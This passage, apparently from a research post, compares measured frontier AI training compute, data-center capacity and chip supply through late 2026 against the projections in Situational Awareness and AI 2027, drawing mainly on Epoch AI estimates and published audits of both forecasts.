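Anthropic has not confirmed any of this, and Epoch AI has not adopted it. No FLOP figure appears to be public for Claude Fable 5 either, and any guess about its size would have to be based on the guesses about Mythos.

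### Meta

Llama 3.1 405B is the best documented run in the table. Meta reported the total of 3.8e25 FLOP in its paper, and it is the only developer in the table that has let outsiders check an estimate based on chips against one based on parameters.

Epoch AI's preliminary figure for its intended successor, Llama 4 Behemoth, is only 1.4 times as high. The final total could be larger, or smaller if Meta stopped training early, but the figure probably isn't off by enough to matter because Behemoth would have needed ten times as much compute to match Grok 4.

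Meta does not appear to have published a FLOP figure for Muse Spark, its 2026 model, so the company that was once the most open of the five developers is now about as closed as the rest. Its last public figure is far below the record.

### The largest known run

In the estimates above, three models have set a new record for training compute since GPT-4: Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023 (5.0e25 FLOP), Grok-3 in February 2025 (4.6e26) and Grok 4 in July 2025 (5e26). Gemini's record is doubtful because its figure is a guess. Without guesses, GPT-4 held the record until Llama 3.1 405B passed it in July 2024. The date of Grok-3's record is more certain. Even at 3.1e26, Grok-3 used six times the highest estimate for any earlier model, and GPT-4.5, which Nesov guesses used 3e26, came out ten days later.

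Grok 4's lead over Grok-3 is much less certain. Their estimates differ by 8%, and Epoch AI rates the Grok-3 figure as accurate only to within a factor of three. But if xAI's description of its reinforcement learning is right, Grok 4 must have used more compute, because xAI trained it further than Grok-3.

Grok 4 is still the largest known run by published estimates, but Epoch AI's September 2026 statement to that effect may be out of date. The same page named Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest AI data center, with about 700,000 H100e, but Epoch AI's dashboard lists Colossus 2 at more than twice that, so parts of the page were out of date. The dashboard's 5 November 2026 update gives the growth rate of frontier training compute but does not name a largest run.

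GPT-6 Astra probably used more training compute than Grok 4. If OpenAI used 100,000 GB200s, the run would have passed Grok 4's estimated 5e26 FLOP after 58 days at 40% utilization, or 77 days at 30%, and the shortest duration Infobae reports is 90 days. Astra would be smaller only if the press reports are badly wrong about the duration or the chips are older than the site suggests. Mythos may have passed Grok 4 five months before Astra, but that depends on Nesov's assumption about power.

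The record therefore changed in either April or September 2026. The new record is about 1e27 FLOP on the best available evidence, with a range of roughly 6e26 to 1.5e27. Unlike the 5e26 figure for Grok 4, this one is calculated from press reports, and Epoch AI has not published an estimate that would confirm it.

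## Measured growth of the largest runs against both projections

Until early 2025, the largest known training run grew faster than the half an order of magnitude a year projected in Situational Awareness. It has grown much more slowly since. By September 2026, average growth since GPT-4 was close to the projected rate or somewhat below it, depending on the starting date. The largest run was also far smaller than AI 2027 had projected.

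### Growth from the GPT-4 baseline

The growth rate is the number of OOMs between GPT-4 and a later run, divided by the years between them:

growth per year = log10(later run ÷ GPT-4) ÷ years since GPT-4

Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 4.6e26 for Grok-3, which is 21.9 times as much, or 1.34 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more. Grok-3 came out 23 months after GPT-4, so training compute grew by 0.70 OOMs a year between the two releases. If the count starts in August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, growth was 0.54 OOMs a year over 2.5 years.

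The table repeats the calculation for later runs. The last row shows what the rate would be if Grok 4 were still the largest run at the end of 2026.

| Run | Date | FLOP | OOMs above GPT-4 | OOMs a year from March 2023 | OOMs a year from August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | Feb 2025 | 4.6e26 | 1.34 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 5e26 | 1.38 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Nesov's guess) | Jun 2026 | 1.3e27 | 1.79 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
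| GPT-6 Astra (from press reports) | Sep 2026 | about 1e27 | 1.68 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Nothing larger than Grok 4 | Dec 2026 | 5e26 | 1.38 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

Accepting only Epoch AI's published estimates leads to the last row, but that is probably too strict because it ignores the press reports on GPT-6 Astra.

The rates in the August 2022 column are slightly too low because they use the later models' release dates. For example, dating Grok-3 to early January 2025, when xAI had finished pre-training it, raises its rate only from 0.54 to 0.55.

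Errors in the GPT-4 figure matter more, especially for the early runs. Across Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4, Grok-3's growth rate from March 2023 ranges from 0.53 to 0.91 OOMs a year. Astra's range is narrower, 0.39 to 0.60, because the same error is spread over more years. If Grok-3 used only 3.1e26 FLOP, as the simple calculation from its chips suggests, its rate from March 2023 is 0.61.

Nesov's 1.3e27 also needs adjusting because it is in 8-bit operations, while *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post on the future of training compute, gives GPT-4's compute in 16-bit operations. Some of the growth between the two may therefore come from the switch to lower precision. Halving Nesov's figure to 6.5e26 lowers the growth rate from 0.55 to 0.46 OOMs a year. If each chip instead worked as fast as Epoch AI's figures imply for Grok 4, the total is 8.9e26 FLOP and the growth rate is 0.50 OOMs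 a year, the same as Aschenbrenner's.

Comparing cluster speeds avoids having to guess how long each run lasted or how efficiently it used its chips. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 A100s with a combined peak of 7.2e18 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Astra's reported 100,000 chips would have a peak of 2.5e20 FLOP/s if they were GB200s. That would be 35 times as fast, an increase of 1.54 OOMs, or 0.38 OOMs a year measured from August 2022 and 0.44 from March 2023. Both rates are below half an OOM a year and agree reasonably well with those in the table.

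### The slowdown after Grok-3

The average growth rate since GPT-4 combines a fast period and a slow one. Astra's 1e27 FLOP is 2.2 times Grok-3's 4.6e26, and xAI released Grok-3 nineteen months earlier. That is growth of 0.21 OOMs, or about 1.6 times, a year. If Astra used 1.5e27 FLOP, the top of its plausible range, the rate rises to 0.32 OOMs a year. Also using the lower estimate for Grok-3 raises it only to 0.43.

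Growth measured from Grok-3 looks slow because the compute record rises in jumps, and this measurement starts just after one. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 and trained with 3.8e25 FLOP, came just before that jump. Compute grew by 0.66 OOMs a year between that model and Astra. Both starting points skew the growth rate, so comparing each run with a projection for the same date is a better test than comparing pairs of runs.

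OpenAI's releases also show the slowdown. Each GPT release before GPT-5 was roughly two OOMs larger than the one before, as Transformer describes, and GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. But according to Epoch AI, its final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI probably first reached about 1e27 FLOP with Astra, thirteen months after GPT-5, and that total includes any reinforcement learning done in the reported period.

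### The runs against the projected paths

The next table compares the largest run at four dates with both projections. The half-OOM column gives a range because the lower figure counts from GPT-4's release and the higher from the end of its training. The AI 2027 column shows the latest model that OpenBrain would have finished by each date.

| Date | Half an OOM a year | AI 2027 | Largest run, best estimate |
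|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | 1.8e26 to 3.6e26 FLOP | Agent-0 still in training | 4.6e26 (Grok-3) |
| Jul 2025 | 2.9e26 to 5.7e26 | 1e27 (Agent-0) | 5e26 (Grok 4) |
| Feb 2026 | 5.7e26 to 1.1e27 | 4e27 (Agent-1) | 5e26 (Grok 4) |
| Sep 2026 | 1.1e27 to 2.2e27 | 4e27 (Agent-1) | about 1e27 (GPT-6 Astra) |

Grok-3 was above the half-OOM path on either count. Grok 4 was inside the range five months later, but mostly because the path had risen. By February 2026 the path had passed Grok 4. Astra brought the largest run back to the edge of the range, and the uncertainty in Astra's compute, roughly 6e26 to 1.5e27 FLOP, extends into the range.

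Aschenbrenner's projection of training clusters implies a run of about 2e27 FLOP in August 2026. If Astra used 1e27, the largest run was about half that size, a small miss for a forecast made two years earlier from an uncertain baseline. His most confident claim, a hundredfold increase over GPT-4 by the end of 2027, is still quite achievable. It requires about 2e27 FLOP, which means doubling Astra's compute in fifteen months, or growing by 0.24 OOMs a year. Even the slow growth rate since Grok-3 would get close. The thousandfold increase he called plausible is much less likely, because it would take a run twenty times the size of Astra's in the same fifteen months.

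AI 2027 missed by more than Situational Awareness did. Grok 4 used half of Agent-0's 1e27 FLOP, and in the scenario OpenBrain finished Agent-0 two months before Grok 4 came out. The projection was already too high when the AI Futures Project published it in April 2025. By then Agent-0 would have been in training for six months, and the largest known run was Grok-3, at 4.6e26 FLOP.

The gap then widened because Agent-1 used four times as much compute as Agent-0. In February 2026, when Agent-1 was due to finish, Grok 4 was still the largest run with a published estimate, at one-eighth of Agent-1's 4e27 FLOP. Astra used about a quarter of Agent-1's compute, and Mythos 5 used a third if Nesov's guess is right. Dean's path reached 1e27 FLOP in May 2025, sixteen months before OpenAI released Astra.

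To match Agent-2, a developer would have to finish a 2e28 FLOP training run by March 2027. That is 20 times Astra, 40 times Grok 4 and about 950 times GPT-4. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data center could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size each month. Lee expected Colossus 2 to more than double that rate by the end of 2026, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. A run the size of Agent-2 would take about nineteen months at 50 a month and a little over four at 225, but Fairwater isn't expected to reach that speed until well after March 2027.

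Therefore, no single site could start now and finish in time. A developer would need to have been training across several linked sites for months already, as Dean's schedule assumes. His intermediate figure of 1e28 FLOP in late 2026 is less demanding but still ten times the size of Astra's run.

### How Epoch AI fits its trend

Epoch AI still reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOMs, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times. The growth rate since Grok-3 is much lower, at 1.6 times a year, but it measures something different.

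Epoch AI's 2025 analysis of training durations estimated compute growth from the 42 language models published since 2020 that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's compute against its publication date. This gave a growth rate of 4.8 times a year, with a 90% interval of 4.1 to 5.6 times, or 0.61 to 0.75 OOMs a year.

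The interval describes how precisely the 42 models determine the slope, not the range in which the next large run should fall. It also doesn't account for errors that affect many models in the same direction. For example, if Epoch AI underestimates the training compute of closed models released late in the period, the fitted growth will be too slow, and the interval won't reflect this.

The trend for language models was less certain when Aschenbrenner wrote. Epoch AI had found growth of 5.0 times a year since mid-2020, with a 90% interval of 3.1 to 7.3. The lower bound is 0.49 OOMs a year, so Aschenbrenner's rate of half an OOM a year was just inside that interval, but it is outside the 2025 interval.

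Epoch AI also checked whether the result depended on how many models count as the frontier. The growth rates stayed fairly stable at every cutoff from the single largest model to the twenty largest. Epoch also fitted separate trends for individual companies, and found that the training compute of OpenAI's largest models grew 5 times a year between August 2017 and May 2024, with an interval of 3 to 10. The compute of OpenAI's largest run grew about 3 times a year from GPT-4's release to Astra's, which is at the bottom of that interval.

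If training compute had grown fivefold each year from GPT-4's release, it would have reached 4.6e26 FLOP in February 2025, which equals Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3. The same rate gives 5.9e27 FLOP by September 2026, six times the best estimate for Astra. If Epoch AI's trend has continued, either Astra used several times as much compute as press reports imply, or some developer has completed a run of several times 1e27 FLOP without outsiders finding out.

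Part of the historical growth in training compute came from runs getting 1.4 times longer each year. That can't continue indefinitely, because at some point a developer does better to wait for improved chips and algorithms than to start a longer run. Epoch AI estimated that the longest sensible run lasts about 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training times would reach that limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

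After that, compute could grow only as fast as the computing speed behind each run. Epoch AI fitted that speed directly for 19 models and found that it grew 3.2 times a year, or 0.51 OOMs, with an interval of 2.3 to 4.3 times. Aschenbrenner's rate could therefore match the late 2020s better than the years he based it on.

The limit on run length also affects AI 2027. Dean assumed that Agent-2 would train for twelve months, which is inside Epoch AI's interval but well above its central estimate. At 8.6 months on the same chips, Agent-2 would have used about 1.4e28 FLOP instead of 2e28.

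### Why a long fit can hide a plateau

A straight line fitted to six years of data responds slowly to changes in the last year or two. Suppose frontier compute grew by 0.7 OOMs a year from January 2020 to January 2025, then stayed flat until September 2026, and developers released frontier models at an even pace throughout. A line fitted to all the models would have a slope of 0.59 OOMs a year, or 3.9 times a year, which would suggest rapid growth even though growth had stopped twenty months earlier.

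If growth had slowed to 0.2 OOMs a year, roughly as it did after Grok-3, instead of stopping, the fitted rate would be 4.2x a year, which is within Epoch AI's interval of 4x to 6x.

The plateau wouldn't show in the quality of the fit either. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a fitted line accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. Epoch AI's 2025 trend has an R² of 0.91. In the example with a complete stop, R² is 0.96, because compute rose so much in the first five years that the line still accounts for nearly all of the variation.

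A similar slowdown happened around 2018, when growth in training compute fell to 4.2 times a year. Epoch AI's average of 5.3 times a year since 2010 does not show this change. Epoch found it by fitting two connected trend lines and choosing the break date that gave the best fit.

That method can't detect a very recent break. Epoch AI considered only dates with at least ten models on each side, so that a few unusual models couldn't produce a false result. Its 2025 sample has about eight models a year, so a slowdown would have to last well over a year before the test could detect it, and longer still if the newest models lacked compute estimates, as nearly all the leading models of 2026 do.

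Missing estimates may be the biggest problem. A model without a FLOP figure can't be included in the fit, so the published rate could stay at 5 times a year simply because Epoch AI has few new models to add. A possible sign of this is that Epoch AI's dashboard gives the increase since 2020 as about 10,000-fold. Growing 5 times a year from the start of 2020, compute would have reached that level in autumn 2025, and by September 2026 it would have increased more than 40,000-fold. The difference could be due to rounding, but it is also about what one would expect if the data stopped in 2025.

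A trend based on the top five models can also keep rising after the largest run stops growing. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 used 1.5e26 FLOP, a third of its figure for Grok-3 but more than its estimate for any earlier Anthropic model. When other companies catch up like this, typical frontier compute grows, but both forecasts made claims about the largest run.

The figure of 5 times a year mostly reflects growth before 2025, so it is weak evidence about 2026 and gives little support to either forecast. The evidence does not show that growth stopped, however.

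### What the published audits measured

Several people have checked the two forecasts against what happened, and most found compute or investment roughly on track. Only some of them looked at the size of training runs.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its AI 2027 scenario by comparing the actual pace of progress with the scenario's pace on each of fifteen numerical predictions about 2025. It estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

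The way the AI Futures Project combined the predictions made a big difference to that result. Seven of the fifteen were about compute, and giving every prediction equal weight would have produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project instead averaged within each category and then across categories, which reduced the influence of compute. It did this because it regards compute as less central to tracking AI progress. Most of its uncertainty about timelines is about how capable a model a given amount of compute will produce, and it can track capabilities directly.

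The higher figures under equal weighting mean that the compute predictions did better than the rest. For example, if the seven compute predictions were exactly on pace, the other eight would have had to average about 53% for the overall mean to be 75%.

Giving compute less weight makes sense for forecasting when AI systems will automate research, but it also makes the 65% figure weak evidence of whether the compute projections held. The AI Futures Project judged that compute was mostly on pace. It made the largest run a possible exception because its best guess was that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5, though it described its uncertainty as "extremely wide".

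GPT-4.5 is hard to use as a baseline because estimates of its training compute differ. On Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4e25 FLOP, Grok 4 used eight times as much compute, which would contradict the AI Futures Project's guess. On Nesov's estimate of 3e26 FLOP, Grok 4 used less than twice as much, which is compatible with that guess. The AI Futures Project was probably assuming a figure closer to Nesov's.

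It also pointed out that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably all built from the same base model. Outsiders generally guess this, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. If so, OpenAI released three generations of its main product without a new large pre-training run between them.

The AI Futures Project's grading of AI 2027 came out before Mythos and Astra, so the figures here update it. Dean's projected runs grow 0.7 OOMs a year between Agent-0 and Agent-2. The largest real run has grown 0.21 OOMs a year since Grok-3 if it is now Astra at 1e27, or 0.34 if Nesov is right about Mythos 5. That is roughly 30 to 50% of the pace in AI 2027, slower than the 65% the AI Futures Project gave for progress overall.

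Situational Awareness has had more audits, the first in June 2025, a year after it came out. That audit drew a line rising half an order of magnitude per year from GPT-4's release and compared individual models with it, mostly using Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | FLOP | Distance from the half-OOM line |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.6e26 | about 0.4 OOMs above |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5e26 | about 0.2 below |
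| GPT-4.5 | 6.4e25 | about 0.5 below |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2e25 | about 0.8 below |

It concluded that the evidence roughly supported Aschenbrenner's pace, with launches scattered about half an OOM on either side of the line. The numbers are sound, but the scatter is a poor test of his claim, because he projected the largest run and many smaller models will always fall below that line. In June 2025 the fairest comparison was Grok-3 alone, which was ahead of the path. At Nesov's figure of 3e26 FLOP, GPT-4.5 would also be about 0.2 OOMs above the line.

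The audit also suggested that counting overhead such as communication between chips could multiply Behemoth's compute several times and might bring it close to the threshold. That would be a mistake in a comparison of FLOP, because moving data between chips takes time, which lowers utilization, but adds no arithmetic. Every other figure in the comparison leaves communication out.

Later audits add little evidence on the growth of the largest runs. A two-year scorecard from mid-2026 rated the growth of effective compute as on track, but it relied on the one-year audit, which was done before the slowdown was visible. In *How did Leopold do?* (2026), Jamie Harris had the AI model Claude check the essay's main claims against evidence from the web as of March 2026, then had Google's Gemini look for errors in two rounds. The listed findings put infrastructure investment and algorithmic efficiency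 ahead of Aschenbrenner's predictions and AI revenue behind them. They don't include an estimate of the largest training run, and their reliability is limited by the sources the AI model found.

Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, went further and called the method of counting OOMs "unusually well calibrated". He cited models' growing use of compute to answer questions, test scores that had risen about as fast as Aschenbrenner expected, and electricity's emergence as the main constraint on new data centers. Aschenbrenner deserves credit for those predictions, but they could all have come true even if the largest run had stayed at Grok 4's size. Dubach also noted that reinforcement learning had driven more of the recent gains than pre-training, which he thought complicated the claim about scaling without refuting it.

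The audits agree less than their verdicts suggest. Those that found Situational Awareness on track either assessed it at a date when Grok-3 was new or looked at investment and capability. Only the AI Futures Project, which considered the largest run in early 2026, suspected that its growth had stalled.

### A forecasting question on a 1e27 run

Forecasters have also been estimating when a training run will pass 1e27 FLOP. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) opened in September 2025 and covers models published by 31 May 2027, with separate probabilities for U.S. and non-U.S. developers.

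The 1e27 threshold was low by historical standards for American developers. Grok 4, the largest known run at the time, had already used half that much compute, and at Aschenbrenner's growth rate the largest run would have passed the threshold by early 2026. Developers outside the United States were much farther from it. The threshold was 28 times Epoch AI's estimate for Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, the largest non-American model on its mid-2025 list.

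Settling the question now depends heavily on Epoch AI's estimates. The organisers first look for a developer's own statement about its training compute. If there isn't one, they use Epoch AI's estimate, whatever its confidence grade. They consult other experts only if Epoch AI has stopped publishing estimates, so Nesov's figure for Mythos 5 doesn't count.

GPT-6 Astra may not settle the question, because its most likely size is almost exactly at the 1e27 FLOP threshold. On the reported hardware, the run would have passed the threshold after about 116 days at 40% utilization, or 93 days at 50%. Unless OpenAI publishes a figure, whether Astra counts as having passed it could depend on the utilization Epoch AI assumes. The 400,000-chip run that Jensen Huang expects OpenAI to do next would pass the threshold easily, even at 30% utilization for 90 days.

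## Data centers, chips and spending against the projections

By September 2026, the largest training run had fallen behind the projections in both Situational Awareness and AI 2027. Companies had still built roughly the data centers and bought roughly the chips that the two reports projected, and they had spent considerably more than either projected.

### The largest site

The table compares the training clusters that Situational Awareness projected with the largest known site of the time, or with GPT-4's cluster for 2022.

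| Year | Projected | Built |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 H100e, 10 MW, $500 million | GPT-4's cluster: about 7,900 H100e, 20 MW |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100e, 100 MW, billions of dollars | Colossus 1 in September: 100,000 H100e, about 150 MW, $3.5 billion of hardware |
| 2026 | 1 million H100e, 1 GW, tens of billions | Colossus 2 in June: 1.11 million H100e, 1.1 to 1.4 GW, $35.8 billion |

The 2022 baseline is a bit lower than Aschenbrenner's because Epoch AI counts an A100 as 0.32 H100 equivalents, while he used about 0.4. An A100 draws up to 400 watts, and a data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, according to a rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. A data center with 25,000 A100s would therefore draw about 20 MW.

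Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page, which tracks the site through satellite images and company filings, puts the site's computing hardware at 946 MW in June 2026. Aschenbrenner's 1 GW projection also included cooling and other overhead, which Epoch AI says adds 20 to 50%. Colossus 2 therefore needed slightly more power than he projected and had slightly more computing capacity.

Colossus 2 has since grown to 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's main data center page. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed it at 946 MW, behind Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site at 1,037 MW. The increase from 10,000 H100e in August 2022 to 1.475 million now works out to 0.51 orders of magnitude a year.

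The intermediate steps also followed the trend. The next table lists some of the sites that held the record, using Epoch AI's history of the largest data centers and its later figures for Colossus 2. The last column shows Aschenbrenner's path, counted from August 2022.

| Date | Largest known site | H100e | Half an OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 200,000 | 180,000 |
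| Jun 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 | 260,000 |
| Oct 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft, partly for OpenAI) | 370,000 | 380,000 |
| Dec 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 460,000 |
| Mar 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 620,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 | 750,000 |
| Jun 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,110,000 | 830,000 |
| Nov 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,330,000 |

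The record stayed between a few percent below the projected path and about a third above it. Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3 times, or 0.52 orders of magnitude (OOMs), a year. Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. An error of that size equals three and a half months of growth on the path of half an OOM a year.

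Aschenbrenner was also right that power would be the main obstacle and that natural gas would be the quick way around it. According to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, only one of SpaceXAI's three data centers in the Memphis area draws firm power from the grid. The other two run on a 1.2 GW gas plant the company built across the state line in Mississippi. So far, his worry that the largest clusters would end up in the Middle East has not come true, since the five largest sites on Epoch AI's list are all in the United States.

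### Who uses Colossus 2

Aschenbrenner's table covers training clusters, and a data center is not necessarily one. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as a single data center if they share an owner or operator and, as a rule of thumb, are less than 10 km apart. The buildings "may or may not be networked together", so a site with more than a million chips may not be able to train one model on a million of them.

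Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, as users of Colossus 2. Measured AI adds Reflection, a startup that builds open models. Epoch AI reported in May that Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, and Measured AI estimates that the deal covers about 325,000 chips. Colossus 1 has about 230,000, according to the counts in OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2*. That would leave Anthropic about 95,000 chips at Colossus 2, or about a fifth of the 440,000 there in June. Google has contracted for about 110,000 more of SpaceXAI's chips. If those are also at Colossus 2, outside customers have nearly half the site.

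The share of the rented capacity that goes to training isn't public. Cursor trains models there, according to Measured AI, but Anthropic could be using its chips mainly to serve customers.

SpaceX's S-1, the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the public, is the best evidence on how the chips are arranged. Epoch AI matches its details to satellite images and gets three stages:

| Date | Chips added | Site total |
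|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s | 278,000 H100e |
| April 2026 | a second cluster of 110,000 GB300s | 556,000 H100e |
| June 2026 | at least 220,000 more GB300s | 1,112,000 H100e |

The filing describes the first two stages as separate clusters. SpaceXAI has an obvious reason to link them, but Epoch AI's account doesn't show that it did. If a single run can use only one of the 110,000-chip clusters, the largest training cluster at the site is 278,000 H100e, and growth since GPT-4's cluster is 0.36 OOMs a year. If the third stage works as one unit, the largest cluster is 556,000 H100e, and growth is 0.44 OOMs a year. Aschenbrenner's projection for 2026 clearly matches the size of the site. It matches the size of the training cluster only if SpaceXAI can run the stages together, and otherwise it is too high by a factor of two to four.

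### Abilene and the size of GPT-6 Astra

Press reports place GPT-6 Astra's training at the Abilene site in Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, so Abilene shows the difference between a site and a training run more directly. The site had about 130,000 H100e in September 2025 and 250,000 by late December, according to Epoch AI. It stayed at that size until May 2026, when it grew to 510,000.

At about 2.5 H100e per chip, 250,000 H100e is 100,000 chips, the number in press reports about Astra. A run of 90 to 120 days that began in late December would have ended in late March or April, leaving about five months for further training and testing before the September release. This timing fits well, but OpenAI hasn't published the dates. The run could also have started in May or later and used half the site.

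Abilene's capacity doubled again in the autumn, from 509,000 H100e in October to 1,019,000 on 1 November, at a cost of $31.2 billion, according to *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI's log of changes to its data. The November total is about 400,000 chips, the number Jensen Huang expects OpenAI to use for its next model.

When OpenAI released Astra, the largest known data center had more than four times the capacity reportedly used to train the model. In early 2025 the two capacities were equal, because xAI trained Grok-3 on the original 100,000 chips of what was then the largest site. A developer using all of Colossus 2 for 100 days could now do a training run about five times the size of Astra's.

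### When runs outgrew the machines

For most of the past decade the mismatch was reversed, and training runs grew faster than the computers they ran on. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman et al., 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, or 0.40 OOMs, because the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year.

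Each year, power needs doubled and hardware costs grew 1.9 times. Both grew more slowly than performance because chips' performance per watt rose 1.34 times a year and their cost per unit of performance fell. Colossus 1, the leader in March 2025, had 200,000 chips that cost about $7 billion and needed 300 MW.

Over roughly the same years, training compute for frontier language models grew 4.8 times a year. Several things can account for the difference:

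- Runs became about 1.4 times longer each year.
- The largest company systems grew 2.7 times a year, against 1.9 times for those of governments and universities, and companies did nearly all the frontier training.
- Multiplying those two rates gives 3.8 times a year, which leaves a factor of about 1.3 a year to explain.

The rest probably came from developers filling more of each machine, training across several sites, and using shorter number formats. In 2019 companies owned only about 40% of the computing power in the dataset, and many leading machines were for science, so AI developers had room to take a larger share of the best hardware. In 2025 OODA Loop singled out Google for its experience training across data centers. Part of the remainder could also be a data error. Pilz and colleagues think their dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing power, and a few large private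 clusters missing from the later years would make growth look slower than it was.

Since autumn 2024, the largest data center site has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, faster than before, while the largest training run has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since Grok-3. Developers have had the hardware for larger runs but, as far as outsiders can tell, have not used it for them.

The largest data centers will probably fall behind Aschenbrenner's path by 2028. He projects 10 million H100e and 10 GW for that year. Epoch AI expects the largest site by January 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100e, compared with about 5 million on Aschenbrenner's path at that point. The largest planned site by power is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2.3 GW in the second quarter of 2028, according to Epoch AI. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so a 10 GW site for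 August 2028 would have to be under construction already.

Data center plans also fall behind schedule. Epoch AI's history showed New Carlisle reaching 820,000 H100e in June 2026, but its log dates that step to 19 October. In the same month, Epoch AI cut its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e.

### The world's chips

AI 2027 began its compute projections from the supply of chips, and Dean projected a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then. Chips take time to install, and if the delay is one quarter, about 16 million were running. Dean's "available" chips could mean chips sold or chips running, and his projection falls between the two estimates.

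Dean put the stock at 8.5 million at the end of 2024 and projected that it would roughly double in a year. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled during 2025, which implies about 6.7 million at the start. The stock grew faster than Dean expected but from a smaller base, so the two errors cancelled out.

Nobody has published a total for the end of 2026, but one can be worked out from Epoch AI's figures. Cumulative sales rose from 16 million to 20 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, so manufacturers sold about 4 million that quarter. Epoch AI has quarterly sales growing 2.5-fold a year, which would put them at about 5, 6.3, 7.9 and 10 million in the quarters of 2026. That would add 29 million, for a total of 49 million sold by the end of the year and 39 million running.

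Dean projected 40 million. If he meant chips in use, he was almost exactly right, and if he meant chips sold, he was about 20% too low. A two-quarter delay in installation would leave only 31 million running. Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales typically have a 90% interval of about 1.5 times in either direction, so the data aren't precise enough to distinguish between these cases with any confidence. They do rule out a chip shortfall large enough to explain why the largest run fell so far behind Agent-1.

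Dean's forecasts for individual owners varied more in accuracy. He expected Google to add 2.2 million H100e in 2025, for a total of about 4 million. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million and was running 4 million. Dean's forecast implied about 2.7 million for Meta, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 2.3 million. He took Elon Musk's spending plans at face value and expected xAI to add 1.3 million in one year, for a total of 1.5 million. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had 615,000 (interval 551,000 to 700,000), less than half of Dean's projection, six months before it built the largest data center in the world.

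### What the leading companies had

Chip ownership is a poor measure of how much computing capacity an AI developer can use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their capacity, while Google owns far more than it gives to its AI lab, Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) therefore estimates the capacity each developer uses for research, training and serving users, whoever owns it. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 with the world shares Dean gave for the end of 2024 and projected for the end of 2027.

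| Developer | H100e, Dec 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million running | Dean, end of 2024 | Dean, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% | 5% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% | 6% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% | 4% | 11% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% | 4% | 6% |
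| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% | 2% | 12% |

Together the five had about 38% of the world's running chips. Dean forecast that their combined share would rise from 21% to 65% in three years. A steady rise would have reached about 36% by the end of 2025, so his forecast has held so far. Ownership has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

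Dean projected that the leading company would average 1 million H100e over 2025. OpenAI's compute grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100e during the year, which averages 0.9 million if growth was exponential and 1.1 million if it was linear. The projection falls between the two, which is as close a match as the estimates can show. Counting the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers would add about 25%, according to Epoch AI, though OpenAI doesn't control them.

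The AI 2027 scenario uses a less careful figure than Dean's table, giving OpenBrain a network of 2.5 million H100e in late 2025. That is above the top of the estimated range for OpenAI's whole fleet at the time. Only Google DeepMind could have had that many, and only at the very top of its range.

For 2026 Dean projected an average of 4 million. There are two ways to check it before the year is over.

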